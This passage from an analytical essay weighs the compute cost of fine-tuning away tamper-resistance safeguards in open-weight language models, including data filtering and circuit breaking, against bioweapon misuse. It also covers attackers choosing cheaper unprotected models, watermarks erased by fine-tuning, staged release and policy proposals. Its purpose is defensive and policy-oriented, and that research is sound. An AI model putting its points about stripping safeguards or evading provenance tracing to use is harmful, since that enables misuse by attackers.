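The post's cost model includes only compute. An attacker with a $10,000 budget who needed $20,000 of training data couldn't proceed, whatever the exponent or the size of the AI model, unless someone had already shared a suitable dataset. Casper and colleagues list whether data can be a real bottleneck as an open question.

Laboratory work may matter more than either. The post concedes that the other costs of producing a biological weapon may stop people with small budgets before the cost of compute does, while another $10,000 may not deter someone who can pay for the laboratory work. A compute cost of that size would then matter only to the fairly narrow group who could afford everything else. If that group is small, a favourable exponent adds little safety unless it raises the cost far above $10,000.

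It is also unclear what an attacker gains by reaching a recovery threshold. According to the post, there is "no clean moment" when a safeguard breaks. O'Brien and colleagues say their exam tests factual knowledge, whereas real assistance may also require skills such as interpreting images and using software tools. A model could therefore pass the exam and still be of little practical use, in which case the estimated circumvention cost is too low.

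The cost could also be an overestimate, because a model can use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model generate 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their own models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. Filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking did not, which suggests that the two safeguards complement each other. But none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the abstracts.

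O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the right document could read it without the model, so a model that depends on search may offer limited extra help. This argument seems less convincing for a capable model that can find and combine many documents. Human experts search their own subject better than novices. Casper and colleagues think language models may also search better in subjects they know, but they know of no direct test in large models.

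### Attackers can choose their model

The post calculates the cost of attacking one particular model, but an attacker can choose any open-weight model that is good enough for the purpose. The relevant cost is therefore that of the cheapest such model to attack. If k is 1 and two models have the same safeguard, the one with a tenth of the parameters costs a tenth as much to attack. A cost that rises with size thus gives attackers a reason to look for smaller models.

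Smaller models catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models that run on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, though this is the price of running models, not fine-tuning them, and the decline also reflects competition and better hardware. By helping smaller models catch up, software progress weakens protection even though it does little to make an existing model cheaper to fine-tune. A safeguard on a 700-billion-parameter model could stay intact for three years but offer no protection after the first, if an unprotected 30-billion-parameter model can do the same work by then.

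Unprotected alternatives seem to be common. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language model families released in 2025. Six mentioned some safety-related selection of training data, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Developers may not report every method they use, so some of the ten may have had such training.

The post acknowledges the problem in its discussion of adoption. Every relevant developer would have to use even an excellent safeguard, voluntarily or by law, because a single holdout could defeat its purpose. This is also true of the largest models, although agreement may be easier there because fewer organisations can build them.

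### Whether to keep building safeguards

The post recommends giving lower priority to safeguards that don't show superlinear scaling, unless they serve some purpose other than raising the cost of compute. It also recommends concentrating on large models, since safeguards on small ones will soon be trivial to undo. If no safeguard scales well, its author thinks the field needs a roughly hundredfold improvement at constant size, which would take several more advances as large as data filtering. Those might take years, and meanwhile most of the AI industry is working to make training cheaper.

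A cut-off at k = 1 is too simple, even within the post's own model. If an attack already costs $1,000 at 7 billion parameters, an exponent of 0.7 is enough to meet the hardware-only target at 700 billion. DETER has a far higher exponent but would probably miss the target because its measured starting cost is too low. The cost at the size the developer wants to release matters more than the exponent, which is useful mainly for estimating that cost when a full-size test is too expensive.

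The existing measurements are also too weak to justify dropping any safeguard, including document filtering, whose exponent is below 1 only because of a difference of about half a training step.

The case for using safeguards to gain time depends on how much time is needed. The post uses three years as a working assumption but leaves the question open. For one year of protection with r = 1.4, the attack has to cost $14,000, and the required exponents drop to 1.8 at 70 billion parameters and 0.9 at 700 billion, so a constant step count would be enough for the larger model. Even a short delay could be valuable if someone uses it to put other defences in place.

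Safeguards also help prevent accidents, and the exponent hardly matters for that purpose. Companies routinely fine-tune models on their own documents. A safeguard that survives harmless fine-tuning, as filtering did in *Deep Ignorance*, is useful even if a determined attacker could remove it for $20.

Others want more investment in tamper resistance. *Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks* argues that refusals should be built to resist fine-tuning and direct changes to the weights, and describes the available techniques as new but promising. It also calls on researchers to measure how improvements in tamper resistance change the cost of an attack. The post's author wants the same measurements before deciding what to fund.

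Casper and colleagues would combine safeguards with other measures. They consider each method imperfect but expect a combination to reduce risk substantially. One measure is staged release, in which a developer gives access to a limited group, or keeps part of the model on its own servers, and watches for problems before publishing all the weights. Another is monitoring after release, for example with watermarks that identify a model or tools that trace which model it was derived from.

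These measures also have limits. Staged release can reveal a danger in time to cancel publication, but it gives no further control once the weights are out. Common modifications such as fine-tuning can make current watermarks undetectable, and tracing descent across a large hosting site would take millions of comparisons between models. Monitoring can show researchers how a model spreads, but it doesn't stop anyone from using it. The combination has the advantage of not depending on the step exponent. If tamper resistance turns out to scale poorly, a developer who has tested the model during a staged release can still decide not to publish the weights.

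A more cautious approach is to assume that attackers will remove every safeguard and to evaluate the model without them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that the company delayed the release in July 2025 for extra testing, fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks under controlled conditions, and published it after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Hundreds of versions with the refusals removed have appeared since. The article objects that each developer decides alone, without shared standards, and that the baseline of existing models keeps changing. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported such a test before release.

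Official advice has treated safeguards as a supporting measure. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned from a panel of experts, warned that nobody can withdraw all copies of a model once its weights are public (quoted by O'Brien and colleagues). The UK AI Security Institute's guidance from the same year covers training data, tamper-resistant training, testing under tampering, staged release and tracking. Casper and colleagues, four of whom work at the institute, cite this guidance in support of a holistic approach. Their paper, which is not a government position, says it isn't yet clear whether developers can build in enough tamper resistance to meaningfully hinder misuse.

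Some proposals for government action start from the possibility that safeguards can't be made robust enough. Kim's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* sets out four classes of intervention for the United States, most of which would apply only if the government first found that open-weight models pose an unacceptable risk. Kim would prefer safeguards to become robust enough to make all four unnecessary.
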